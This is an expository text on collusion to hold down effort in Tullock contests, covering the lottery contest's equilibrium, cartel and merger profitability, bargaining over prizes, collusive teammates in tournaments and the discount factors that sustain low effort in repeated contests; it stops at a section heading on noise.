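# Collusion on low effort in Tullock contests: theory, experiments and observed cases

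## The Tullock contest and what contestants could gain by holding back

A Tullock contest is an economic model of rivals who spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and who lose what they spend whether or not they win. The spending may be money, time or work, and economists call all of it effort. A steelmaker and a carmaker are in such a contest when they lobby over a steel tariff, because each pays for lobbyists and the one that spends more is more likely to prevail. So are two laboratories racing for the same patent, and two parties to a lawsuit who pay lawyers and experts to win a fixed sum. Much of this spending cancels out. If both sides halved it, their odds would stay the same and both would be better off, so they have a reason to agree on low effort. Each also has a reason to break the agreement, because a little extra spending raises its odds considerably when its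 rival is holding back.

The model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who set it out in a 1980 essay, reprinted as Tullock (2001), *Efficient Rent Seeking*. Rent seeking means spending resources to capture a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing something. Most other contributors to the volume where the essay first appeared assumed that rent seekers would together spend the full value of the privilege, but Tullock opened by denying that they had to. He also had courtrooms in mind, having published *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* in 1975. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) quotes his remark that the setting of the 1980 model "had much resemblance to a court trial". Economists now also use the model as their standard one for lobbying, research races and elections.

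### From effort to odds

The core of the model is the contest success function, the rule that turns everyone's effort into each contestant's probability of winning. For n contestants with efforts x₁ to xₙ, Tullock's function gives contestant i the probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

and gives everyone an equal chance if nobody spends anything. The exponent r sets how much the outcome depends on effort. Take two contestants who spend 20 and 10. With r = 0 effort is irrelevant and each wins half the time. With r = 1 the bigger spender wins two times in three, and with r = 3 eight times in nine. As r grows without limit, the bigger spender wins for certain.

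The case r = 1 is the lottery contest, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, just as someone who buys a third of the tickets in a raffle has a one-third chance of winning. Experimenters choose this version most often, according to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) in *Experimental Research on Contests*.

### What each contestant spends in a single contest

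Suppose that n players compete once in a lottery contest for a prize worth V. They are risk-neutral, which means that they care about their average winnings and nothing else. If the others spend X in total, a player who spends x expects

π = V·x/(x + X) − x.

One more unit of effort costs one unit and raises the chance of winning by X/(x + X)². The player should keep spending until the gain has fallen to the cost, which is the first-order condition:

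V·X/(x + X)² = 1.

The left side shrinks as x grows, so the point where the two sides meet is a maximum. Now let all n players reason this way and spend the same amount. Then X = (n − 1)x and x + X = nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Solving for x gives

x* = (n − 1)V/n².

Each player wins with probability 1/n, so their expected payoff is V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n². These efforts form the one-shot equilibrium because no player gains by changing their own effort while the others keep to theirs. Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that the lottery contest between identical players has no other equilibrium.

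Dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the contestants' total effort uses up. In the lottery contest with n players it is (n − 1)/n, which is half with two players, three quarters with four and nine tenths with ten. As the number of players grows, each spends less but the total rises. The total approaches the full value of the prize only when there are very many players, so Tullock's objection was right for small groups.

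A higher exponent r raises equilibrium effort. With two players, each spends rV/4, so dissipation is r/2, and at r = 2 they together spend the entire prize and each has an expected payoff of zero. Above r = 2 the formula no longer holds. At r = 3 and a prize of 120, it would have each player spend 90 and lose 30 on average, though either could avoid a loss by spending zero. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that symmetric equilibrium play above r = 2 means choosing effort at random according to fixed probabilities. They also showed that average total effort in equilibrium never exceeds the prize, although the formula had for years seemed to predict that it would.

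### A prize of 120

In *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*, Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018) ran a two-player lottery contest for a prize of 120 units of laboratory money. By the formula, each player's equilibrium effort is 120/4 = 30. Each then has an even chance of winning the 120, for an expected payoff of 60 before paying for effort and 30 after.

If both players spend nothing, each still has an even chance of winning and expects to earn 60. This is full collusion, and it doubles their expected payoffs. They gain less from partial collusion, in which both spend the same positive amount below 30. Equal cuts don't change the odds, so each player's expected payoff rises by one unit for every unit that both cut.

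Full collusion multiplies each player's expected earnings by the number of players, n, from V/n² in equilibrium to V/n. Brookins and Jindapon (2024), in *Collusion in Large Contests*, kept the prize at 120 and put four players in each contest. In equilibrium, each player spends 22.5 and has expected earnings of 7.5. If all four spent nothing, each would have expected earnings of 30.

All this assumes that the players are alike, and when they are not, one of them may prefer to fight. Corchón works out the case in which two players value the prize differently. The one who values it more does better in the contest than with an even chance at no cost, provided that player's valuation is more than about 2.4 times the other's. Suppose the prize is worth 300 to one side and 100 to the other. In equilibrium the first side spends 56.25, wins three times in four and expects to gain 168.75 after spending.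 An even chance at no cost would be worth only 150 to it. A litigant or lobbyist in that position will turn down a truce with equal odds and want better ones.

### Why low effort is not an equilibrium of one contest

Full collusion fails in a single contest because, if the rival spends nothing, the smallest positive effort is all of the effort and wins for certain. With whole-number efforts and a prize of 120, a player who spends 1 gets 119 instead of 60, and the rival gets nothing.

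The table shows the same test for looser agreements, using the formula above. The "best breach" is the effort that gives a player the highest payoff when the rival sticks to the agreed amount.

| Both agree to spend | Each expects | Best breach | Breaker expects | Rival who kept to the agreement expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1 | 119 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 60.7 | 24.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 29 | 42.0 | 29.0 |
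| 30 | 30 | none | – | – |

A player can gain by breaking any agreement to spend less than 30, but the gain shrinks quickly as the agreed spending rises. It is 59 for an agreement on zero, about 11 for one on 10, and 2 for one on 20. The most profitable agreement is therefore also the most tempting to break. If both players have agreed to spend nothing, one who spends 1 takes the whole prize, while total effort stays at a thirtieth of one player's normal level. Very low total spending therefore does not prove to an outside observer that the contestants are sharing the prize.

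The middle column of the table comes from the best response, the effort that pays most against a given effort by the rival. Rearranging the first-order condition gives

x = √(V·X) − X.

In a two-player contest for a prize of 120, the best response to a rival who spends 10 is to spend about 25. The best response peaks at 30, a quarter of the prize, when the rival also spends 30, and this is the equilibrium. It then falls to about 25 against a rival who spends 60, to between 9 and 10 against one who spends 100, and to zero against one who spends 120 or more. Against a rival who spends little, a player can spend less than 30 and still be likely to win. Against one who spends 120 or more, any spending loses money on average.

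A Tullock contest resembles the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a failed agreement, in that private and joint interests conflict. In the dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is a dominant strategy because it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. A contest has no dominant strategy, as Brookins and colleagues point out, so a contestant has to guess the rival's effort to know how best to break an agreement. The experiment by Brookins and colleagues also offered contestants 121 possible efforts, compared with two moves in the dilemma.

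A further difference, which matters more for measuring collusion, is that contestants can spend more than the equilibrium effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium gives the two players their lowest joint payoff, so any departure from it counts as cooperation. In the two-player contest, an effort above 30 is never sensible, because 30 earns more whatever the rival spends. People can still choose it, though, and in experiments they usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts.

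### Dividing the prize instead of drawing a winner

Some contests have no single winner. Firms that advertise against each other, for example, split a market roughly in proportion to their spending. A proportional-prize contest models this by giving each contestant a share of the prize equal to their share of total effort. A player who makes a third of the effort receives 40 of the 120 for certain, instead of the lottery's one-in-three chance of 120. The average winnings are the same, so for risk-neutral players the payoff formula, the first-order condition and the equilibrium of 30 do not change.

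At the equilibrium, a lottery player ends the round either 90 up or 30 down, while a player who receives a share is 30 up every time. People who dislike risk or enjoy winning may not treat the two rules as equivalent. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared the rules with the same subjects and found higher effort under the lottery. Brookins and colleagues found the opposite in repeated contests, so the evidence doesn't show that either rule is generally better for keeping effort low.

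### Repetition and the discount factor

Many rivals compete repeatedly, as Coca-Cola and Pepsi have done for the same customers since the 1950s, with no end in sight. Repetition gives each player a reason to keep an agreement, because the rival can punish a breach in later rounds. In the example, a player who breaks full collusion gains 59 at once but earns 30 less in every later round if the rival goes back to spending 30 for good. Whether the breach is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. At 0.8, a unit in the next round is worth 0.8 now, and a unit in the round after that is worth 0.64. Experimenters reproduce discounting by ending the game at random, so that the discount factor is the probability that another round follows. A probability of 0.8 gives five rounds on average, and 0.5 gives two. The critical discount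 factor is the lowest one at which keeping a given agreement is an equilibrium under a given punishment.

### Two meanings of "less"

Because contestants tend to overspend, saying that they "held back" can mean either that they spent less than they otherwise would have, for instance as strangers who meet once, or that they spent less than the one-shot equilibrium amount.

As an invented example, suppose that strangers competing for the prize of 120 spend 50 each on average, and that pairs who meet repeatedly spend 40 each. Meeting repeatedly has lowered effort by a fifth and raised each player's expected payoff from 10 to 20. But both players still spend a third more than the equilibrium of 30, where each would expect a payoff of 30 without any agreement. Repetition has reduced effort, but calling this collusion would be misleading because effort is still above equilibrium.

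Brookins and colleagues ran some sessions with a continuation probability of 0.8 and others with 0.5. Comparing them shows how a longer horizon affects effort, but not whether anyone colluded in the theory's sense, which requires comparing average effort with 30. Even an average below 30 is not conclusive, since people may spend little for other reasons. For example, Cason and colleagues found that their more risk-averse subjects put in less effort under every prize rule tested.

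Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely compare effort with the equilibrium, because computing it requires knowing what the prize is worth to each side and how effort affects the odds of winning. Chowdhury and colleagues note that in lobbying, patent races and elections, even effort can be impossible to observe. Field evidence on collusion therefore mostly concerns the first benchmark, whether spending fell when rivals reached an agreement or rose when cooperation broke down.

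### Who gains when contestants hold back

The contestants gain, by construction. Whether anyone else does depends on what the effort produces.

Lobbying for a privilege helps decide who gets it but mostly produces nothing, so the hours that lawyers and lobbyists spend on it are lost to other uses. Hillman and Long, in *Rent Seeking* (2017), treat the recognition of this loss as a major contribution of Tullock's school. If two firms would otherwise compete for a monopoly, an agreement to hold back saves real resources, but it doesn't help the customers, who will still pay the monopoly price. The planner in Corchón's analysis, who cares about everyone's welfare, would stop such contests.

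The same planner might subsidise a research race. Findings spread through imitation, licensing and staff who change employers, and Sorokin and Matros describe how, where patent protection is weak, the leader's spending can make its rival's research more productive. Two firms that quietly agree to run small laboratories save money but deprive everyone else of the discoveries. An employer who offers a promotion to the best performer similarly loses if the candidates hold back, because the employer is paying for their effort.

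Spending on a lawsuit can be useful as well as wasteful. Parisi, Luppi and Guerra (2017), in *Gordon Tullock and the Virginia School of Law and Economics*, model a trial in which only the parties produce evidence. Each side spends a quarter of what the case is worth, so together they spend half its value. Parisi, Luppi and Guerra accept that the parties may produce too much evidence or too little, but some of it helps the court decide correctly. Holding back loses some of this benefit, and the contestants' own payoffs don't include that loss. The same is true of public contracts and grants. If a better case takes less money to make, competition gives the stronger candidate a better chance of winning. That advantage disappears under full collusion because the winner is chosen at random.

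## Theory of agreements in a single contest: cartels, outsiders and dividing the prize

In a single contest, a promise to spend little fails because each contestant gains by breaking it. Even if someone can enforce the promise, such as a court or a parent company that owns several of the contestants, the contestants still have to agree to sign. This is hard to arrange with more than a few contestants, because each usually does best by staying out while the others sign.

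Economists call an agreement between contestants explicit collusion, and call it tacit collusion when cooperation rests on the fear of retaliation. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) classifies three works as studies of explicit collusion in one-shot contests: Alexeev and Leitzel's *Collusion and Rent-Seeking* (1991) and *Rent Shrinking* (1996), and Huck, Konrad and Müller's *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (2002). A merger is the simplest case to analyse, since contestants with one owner have no reason to compete with each other.

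### How large a cartel has to be

Take a lottery contest with n identical, risk-neutral contestants and a prize worth V. Let m of them form a cartel that chooses its members' efforts jointly and shares whatever it wins. Only the cartel's total effort affects its odds, so it competes like a single contestant against the n − m outsiders. The contest now has n − m + 1 players, and each of them expects V/(n − m + 1)². Before they combined, the m members together expected mV/n². They gain only if

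n² > m(n − m + 1)².

Kräkel and Sliwka (2002), in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, make the same comparison for firms that spend on promotion to win market share. With two or three firms, every merger is profitable. With four or more, a merger is profitable only if it includes enough of the firms, and the most profitable merger includes all of them.

The table applies the condition to ten contestants and a prize of 1,200. Without a cartel, each spends 108 and expects 12.

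| Cartel members | Their joint payoff before | Cartel's payoff after | Each member's equal share | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 75 | 10.7 | 75 |
| 8 | 96 | 133.3 | 16.7 | 133.3 |
| 9 | 108 | 300 | 33.3 | 300 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 120 | – |

In a contest among ten identical contestants for a prize of 1,200, forming a cartel of seven makes its members worse off, although a cartel of eight would gain. Acting separately, the seven spend 756 in total and have a 70 per cent chance that one of them wins. As a cartel they spend 225 and have a 25 per cent chance. They save 531, but their combined chance of winning falls by 45 percentage points, which is worth 540.

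The outsiders' reaction causes this loss. Each of the three more than doubles its effort, from 108 to 225. Had they all stayed at 108, the cartel would have done best to spend about 300, and its payoff would have risen from 84 to about 277. In the ten-player contest, each outsider faced 972 of rival spending. A player's best response is highest when rivals spend 300 in total, and above that level it rises as rival spending falls, so the outsiders spend more when the cartel cuts back.

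Total effort still falls, from 1,080 to 900. Collusion can therefore reduce total spending and yet leave the colluders poorer. Someone who saw only the outsiders' spending double might conclude that rivalry had intensified.

### Why each contestant prefers that others join

An outsider's expected payoff equals that of the whole cartel. When eight of the ten contestants form a cartel, each outsider expects 133, while each member expects an eighth of that, about 17. A member who leaves, reducing the cartel to seven, expects 75.

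An agreement among all ten has the same weakness. Each member gets 120, but one who leaves and faces the other nine as a single rival expects 300. In general, a member of an all-inclusive cartel gets V/n by staying and V/4 by leaving, so leaving is better when there are five or more contestants. If members share equally and can leave while the rest stay together, no single cartel of any size is stable with five or more contestants.

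Buying out the rivals has the same difficulty. Kräkel and Sliwka let every owner bid for the other firms and set a reserve price for its own, and find that no takeover happens in equilibrium with five or more firms. Suppose one of five firms tries to buy the other four. If only one target refuses, it will face a single merged rival and earn a quarter of the prize, so no target will sell for less than that. Buying all four would therefore cost the whole prize and leave the buyer with nothing.

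The result changes when owners let managers decide how much to spend in the contest and pay them partly on sales. These managers spend more than the owners would, which lowers every firm's profit and makes rivals cheaper to buy. Kräkel and Sliwka find that takeovers can then occur in equilibrium with up to nine firms.

Members of a cartel may be able to stop each other from leaving by agreeing to dissolve it if anyone does. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, compares this rule with one under which the remaining members stay together. If they stay together, the only stable outcome is that everyone competes alone. If the cartel dissolves, an agreement among all contestants can be stable, provided that members don't lose too much by sharing the prize. In the example, a contestant who broke up the group of ten would reduce their payoff from 120 to 12.

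But the nine left behind would not want to carry out the threat, because they expect about 33 each if they stay together and 12 if they split up. Sánchez-Pagés also analyses a game in which groups form one after another and players foresee how the rest will respond. A single group saves the most effort, but where sharing costs little, the first player can profitably stand alone because the others still prefer to combine. Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2002) show that contestants are always better off in one group than divided into several groups of equal size.

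### Acting as one

The cartel in these calculations has a single decision-maker, but many alliances do not. In Sánchez-Pagés's model, each member chooses and pays for its own effort, while the benefits of winning go to the whole group. Each member then relies on the others to spend.

Two contestants who agree to split the prize of 1,200 equally, but choose their effort separately, will spend nothing and never win against two individuals. The individuals spend 300 each, as they would in a two-player contest, so the first unit of effort by a member of the pair raises the pair's chance of winning by 1/600. Winning is worth 600 to that member, so the unit brings in exactly what it costs, and further units bring in less. If the pair controlled its spending jointly, it would spend about 267 and win a third of the time. Contestants also have more reason to leave an alliance whose members choose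 their effort separately. One who leaves such an alliance of ten and competes against the other nine has an expected payoff of 972, compared with 300 against a cartel of nine that controls its spending jointly.

A group that does coordinate its effort must also decide how many entries to keep in the contest. Huck and colleagues study this choice for firms that sell competing products and win customers through sales effort. The firms can keep and promote all their products, which the working-paper version, *Merger and collusion in contests* (2001), calls "collusion", or withdraw some, which it calls "merger". The better choice depends on the convexity of the contest success function, meaning whether each additional unit of effort on a product has a larger or smaller effect than the last.

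With Tullock's function, whether the firms should keep both products depends on the exponent r. An effort of 100 on one product enters the formula as 100ʳ, and 50 on each of two products enters as 2 × 50ʳ. At r = 0.5, one product gives 10 and two give about 14, so the firms should keep both. At r = 2, one product gives 10,000 and two give 5,000, so they should concentrate on one. At r = 1 it makes no difference, which is why the cartel calculation above could ignore the question. An earlier paper, *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000), finds that whether a merger is profitable depends on the form of the contest after it, on how strongly effort affects the outcome and on the number of contestants.

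### Comparison with firms that set quantities

Economists knew of unprofitable mergers from the Cournot oligopoly, a model in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out that some mergers in this model reduce the joint profits of the merging firms. The merged firm cuts its output to raise the price, and the outsiders respond by producing more.

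In the simplest Cournot model, with a straight-line demand curve and identical constant costs, each of n firms earns a profit proportional to 1/(n + 1)². A merger of m firms is profitable only if

(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)².

With ten firms, the left side is 121. The right side is 128 for a merger of eight and 81 for a merger of nine, so a profitable merger needs at least nine firms in the Cournot model, compared with eight in a contest. With three firms, a merger of two is profitable in a contest but not in the Cournot model. Kräkel and Sliwka likewise find more merging in contests than in Cournot markets.

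The Cournot and contest models differ most when the last two rivals combine. Two Cournot firms that merge raise their joint profit by only an eighth, because as rivals they already earned most of the monopoly profit. Two contestants together spend half the prize competing for it, so combining doubles their joint payoff. In both models outsiders benefit when others merge, and the temptation to stay out is the same.

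### Dividing the gains between unequal contestants

An equal split is the obvious agreement between identical contestants, but it can fail when they differ. In the previous section's example, two sides valued a prize at 300 and 100. The first expects 168.75 from competing, so it would reject even odds, which are worth at most 150 to it. The second expects only 6.25 from competing.

Linster (1994), in *Cooperative Rent-Seeking*, analyses such cases with the Nash bargaining solution, which predicts that two parties will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Linster applies it to rivals who are alike, rivals who value the prize differently and rivals who move one after the other. His examples of two-sided conflicts include lobbying by labour and business, lawsuits and gang rivalry. In his model, the parties keep to their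 bargain because the contest is repeated, but the same rule can divide the gains from a binding agreement.

Suppose first that the two sides can agree only on the odds. Both spend nothing, and the first wins with probability p. The rule then maximises

(300p − 168.75) × (100(1 − p) − 6.25).

The first side gains if p is above 0.5625 and the second if p is below 0.9375. The product of their gains is largest halfway between, at p = 0.75, where the first side expects 225 and the second 25. These are the same odds as in the fight. In any two-player lottery contest, bargaining over the odds alone leaves the equilibrium odds unchanged, so each side gains exactly the effort it no longer spends. The two sides can also get these odds by competing with almost no effort. If the first side spends 3 and the second spends 1, the first still wins three times in four.

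Side payments from one contestant to the other allow a better bargain, in which the side that values the prize at 300 takes it and compensates the other. Fighting gives the two a combined payoff of 175, so the agreement creates a surplus of 125, which the Nash solution splits equally. The first side pays the second 68.75 and is left with 231.25. Both do better than under an agreement on odds, and the second side gets nearly three times as much.

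The payment depends on what each side would get from a fight, so the weaker side has a reason to exaggerate how much it values the prize. If it convinces its rival that it values the prize at 200 instead of 100, the same rule raises its payment from 68.75 to 112. If the rival doesn't believe the claim, the two sides may fight. The Nash solution leaves out this risk because it assumes that both sides know the true values.

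### Payments that no court will enforce

A side payment also gives one party a chance to cheat. A recipient who is paid before the contest can keep the money and go on lobbying, and a winner who is due to pay afterwards can refuse. In an ordinary sale the injured party could sue, but judges commonly refuse to enforce agreements to suppress competition or to buy influence.

In *McMullen v. Hoffman* (1899), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a profit-sharing agreement between two contractors who had secretly coordinated their bids for a water pipeline in Portland, Oregon. The winner kept the profit and the other sued for half, but the Court ruled against him because the agreement was illegal. In *Trist v. Child* (1874), the Court had refused to enforce a contract that promised a lobbyist a share of a claim if Congress paid it. A firm that pays an official directly is in an even weaker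 position, because a lawsuit would reveal the bribe.

Contestants therefore look for arrangements that need no lawsuit. One is a merger, though competition authorities may block it. Litigants can settle out of court, and courts do enforce most of these settlements. In some laboratory contests, the experimenter guarantees the payment. Other rivals must rely on self-enforcing agreements, which hold only while each side expects to lose more from a breach than it would gain.

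### Teammates in elimination contests

Some players can collude without a contract because they already share what they win. *Elimination contests with collusive team players* (Chen and Jin, 2023) studies a tournament in which four equally able players meet in two first-round matches and the winners play a final for one prize. Each match is a Tullock contest. Two of the four are known to be teammates who maximise their joint payoff, and the organiser decides whether they meet in the first round or can meet only in the final.

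To see why the draw matters, suppose every match is a lottery contest and the tournament prize is 1,200. Without collusion, each finalist spends 300 and expects a net gain of 300, so a place in the final is worth 300. Each player therefore spends 75 in the first round and expects a net gain of 75 from the tournament.

If the teammates meet in the first round, they spend nothing on that match and one of them goes through. Their joint payoff doubles from 150 to 300. The other two players still expect 75 each and win as often as before, while total effort falls from 900 to 750.

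If the draw separates the teammates, both may reach the final, where they can take the prize without spending anything. This makes a first-round win more valuable to them, so each raises first-round effort from 75 to 150, while their opponents cut theirs to about 62. The team wins the tournament 71 per cent of the time instead of half, and its joint payoff rises to about 424. Each opponent's expected payoff is only about 26. Total effort averages about 724, and the saving comes from finals between the teammates, who spend nothing.

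| | No collusion | Teammates meet in first round | Teammates drawn apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates' joint payoff | 150 | 300 | 424 |
| Each other player's payoff | 75 | 75 | 26 |
| Expected total effort | 900 | 750 | 724 |

In this case the organiser loses effort under either draw. Chen and Jin, however, find that collusion can hurt or benefit the organiser, depending on how strongly effort determines the winner in each of the two rounds, though it always makes the competition less fair.

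The model treats effort as money, so a teammate who spends nothing in the first round is no stronger in the final. Athletes, by contrast, also benefit from an easy match because it leaves them fresh for the next one. Chen and Jin recall the match between West Germany and Austria at Gijón in the 1982 football World Cup. Critics accused the two teams of fixing the result so that both would advance and Algeria would be eliminated. FIFA later changed the format so that all teams in a group play their last matches at the same time.

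## When repeated contests can sustain low effort in theory

Rivals who have no enforceable contract may still keep their effort low if they expect to meet again. For each agreement and punishment, game theorists can calculate a critical discount factor, the minimum weight players must give future payoffs for the agreement to hold. The calculation assumes that players see one another's effort after every round and that no outsider can enter, assumptions that are often untrue of real contests.

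### A known last round

Suppose two players compete ten times for a prize of 120, and both know that the tenth contest is the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so they treat it as a single contest and spend 30 each, whatever happened in the first nine. A threat to retaliate in the tenth contest is therefore not credible in the ninth, and both spend 30 there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth contest, and so on back to the first. Economists call this backward induction. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* uses it to show that players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times defect from the start.

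The argument works because the lottery contest between identical players has only one equilibrium. If it had two, and one were better for everybody, the players could promise to play the better one in the last round if everybody had kept their effort low in earlier rounds.

It also requires credible threats. Two players could agree to spend nothing in the first of three rounds and 30 in each of the other two, each threatening to spend 120 in both later rounds if the other cheats. Without discounting, keeping the agreement earns 60 + 30 + 30 = 120. Cheating earns 119 in the first round and at best nothing after that. Neither would cheat if both believed the threat, but they have little reason to believe it, because a player who spends 120 gains nothing even by winning. Game theorists therefore look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player would want to carry out every threat if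 needed. With a known last round, the only such equilibrium of the repeated lottery contest is for players to choose the one-shot effort in every round.

If chance decides after each round whether there will be another, players never know that a round is the last, so they cannot use backward induction, which starts from a known final round.

### The grim-trigger condition

Under a grim trigger, everyone spends the agreed amount until somebody exceeds it, and then everyone spends the one-shot equilibrium amount in every later round. This threat is credible because nobody gains by departing alone from the one-shot equilibrium.

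Write C for a player's expected payoff in each round while the agreement holds, D for the breaker's payoff in the round of the breach, and N for the payoff in the one-shot equilibrium. With a discount factor of δ, receiving C in every round is worth C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ). A player who breaks the agreement gets D once and N in every later round, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

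C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Planning to break the agreement later doesn't change the condition, because contestants face the same future in every round in which the agreement still holds.

For full collusion in the lottery contest, C is V/n and N is V/n². D is practically V, since the smallest possible effort wins the whole prize. The critical discount factor is therefore

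(V − V/n)/(V − V/n²) = (1 − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n²) = n/(n + 1),

which is also the value that Brookins and Jindapon give. It is 2/3 for two players, 0.8 for four and about 0.91 for ten.

With two players, a prize of 120 and a discount factor of 0.8, full collusion is worth 60/0.2 = 300 to each player. Breaking the agreement is worth 119 now and 30 a round afterwards, for a discounted total of 239. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 120 and breaking it 149, so the agreement collapses.

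The discount factor depends on how often the rivals meet as well as on their patience. Suppose two rivals value a dollar received a year from now at $0.90 today. If they compete every year, their discount factor per contest is 0.9, well above the threshold of 2/3. If they compete every four years, as candidates for an office might, it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, which is slightly below the threshold.

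The exponent r affects this calculation only through the punishment. When nobody else spends anything, the smallest effort wins for certain at any positive r, so D is still V. In the one-shot equilibrium each player spends r(n − 1)V/n², which leaves N = V/n − r(n − 1)V/n². Then D − N = (n − 1)(n + r)V/n², and the critical discount factor becomes

n/(n + r).

The formula holds for r up to n/(n − 1), the highest exponent at which all n players can spend a fixed amount in equilibrium. For two players, the critical value falls from 0.8 at r = 0.5 to 0.5 at r = 2. At r = 2, total spending in the one-shot contest equals the prize, so returning to it gives each player an expected payoff of zero.

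A grim trigger also hurts the player who carries it out. In the two-player lottery contest with a prize of 120, each player earns 30 less per round forever after a breach, so both would gain by returning to zero effort. A player who expects the rival to forgive a breach has less reason to keep the agreement, and the formula does not account for this.

### Agreeing on a little effort instead of none

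Two players with a discount factor of 0.5 cannot sustain full collusion with a grim trigger, but they can come surprisingly close. Suppose they agree to spend c each. The best breach is then an effort of √(Vc) − c, and it pays (√V − √c)². Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2024), in *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, put this payoff into the grim-trigger condition and find a critical discount factor of

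2(√V − 2√c)/(3√V − 2√c).

It falls from 2/3 towards zero as c rises from zero towards the one-shot equilibrium effort, V/4. Solving for c gives the lowest effort that two players can sustain when δ is below 2/3:

c = V(2 − 3δ)²/(4(2 − δ)²).

With a prize of 120 and a discount factor of 0.5, the lowest effort the players can sustain is 120 × 0.25/9, or about 3.3, compared with an equilibrium effort of 30 in a single contest. Each player then expects 56.7 a round, which has a total discounted value of 113.3. A player who deviates does best by spending 16.7, for an expected payoff of 83.3 in that round. The punishment rounds that follow add a discounted 30, so deviating also yields 113.3.

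| Discount factor | Lowest sustainable effort | Cut from the equilibrium of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 15.3 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 98% |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | 100% |

Spending a little protects the agreement because a cheater can no longer be sure of winning with a tiny outlay. Against a rival who spends 3.3, the most profitable way to cheat is to spend 16.7, and the cheater still loses one time in six. By spending 3.3, each player lowers the other's payoff from cheating by more than 35.

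Deck and colleagues point out that some reduction in effort is therefore possible at any positive discount factor. The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so players whose discount factor is below the critical value have no milder form of cooperation to try.

Larger groups can do the same, though they save less. If each of n players agrees to spend a share k of the prize, Brookins and Jindapon give the critical discount factor as

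n(√(n − 1) − n√k)²/(n²(1 − √(k(n − 1)))² − 1).

With a discount factor of 0.5 and a prize of 120, four players can sustain efforts as low as 8.1 each, compared with 22.5 in the one-shot equilibrium. Ten players can sustain about 7.2 each, compared with 10.8. In this version of the grim trigger, players punish when total effort exceeds the agreed total, so they don't need to know who broke the agreement, but the punishment hurts everyone.

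### Harsher punishments

Returning to the one-shot equilibrium is a fairly mild punishment, since each of two players still expects a quarter of the prize in every round. Dilip Abreu worked out in the 1980s how severe a credible punishment can be, and Boudreau and Shunda note that his approach can support a wider range of collusion. They use the grim trigger because it already sustains full collusion when players are patient enough. When players are less patient, whether they can sustain collusion can depend on the punishment.

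In the lottery contest, the following rule is enough. Everyone spends nothing. If somebody breaks the agreement, everyone spends the whole prize, V, for one round and then goes back to zero. If somebody fails to spend V in the punishment round, everyone faces another punishment round. At the start of a punishment, a player who goes along with it can expect

P = V/n − V + δV/(n(1 − δ)).

The first two terms are the loss in the punishment round, and the last is the value of the collusion that follows.

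The rule has to survive two tests. One is whether a player would sit out the punishment. The others together spend at least V, so any positive effort loses money on average and the best alternative is to spend nothing. That earns zero now and brings on a new punishment in the next round, worth δP today. Going along is at least as good if P ≥ δP, which means that P must not be negative. Setting P to zero or more and solving for δ gives

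δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

The other test is whether a player would break the agreement to begin with. Full collusion is worth V/(n(1 − δ)), which equals P + V. A breach is worth V now and δP from the next round on. Collusion is at least as good if P + V ≥ V + δP, which again requires that P not be negative, so the same threshold applies to both tests.

With two players, the lowest discount factor that can sustain collusion is 1/2. At that discount factor and with a prize of 120, collusion is worth 120 to each player. A player who cheats takes 120 at once, then loses 60 in the punishment round and returns to collusion, which is worth 60 after discounting. The punishment is therefore worth zero overall, and cheating gains nothing. Skipping the punishment also gains nothing, because the player gets zero in that round and faces the same punishment in the next.

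| Players | Critical value for full collusion, grim trigger | Critical value, one round at full prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

No other punishment can sustain collusion at a lower discount factor. A player can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so rivals cannot push the value of its future below zero. A player who breaks the agreement takes V at once, so collusion must be worth at least V to each player, which again requires a discount factor of at least (n − 1)/n. The harsher punishment helps small groups most, because in a large group each player earns so little in the one-shot equilibrium that returning to it is already close to the worst outcome.

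Punishing a breach by spending the full value of the prize is expensive. When two players each spend 120 on a prize of 120, one breaks even and the other loses 120. Both need enough money to do this, and they need to agree that a breach has happened. If one player mistakes an innocent error for cheating, a single round of punishment costs the pair 120 in total, which is what that player would have earned on average from two rounds of full collusion.

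Rivals could also take turns winning instead of leaving each round to chance. This is harder to sustain because the player waiting for a turn gets nothing in the current round. For two players, the critical discount factor is about 0.76 with a grim trigger, and about 0.62 if the punishment reduces the total value of the deviator's future payoffs to zero.

### Two opposite results on noise

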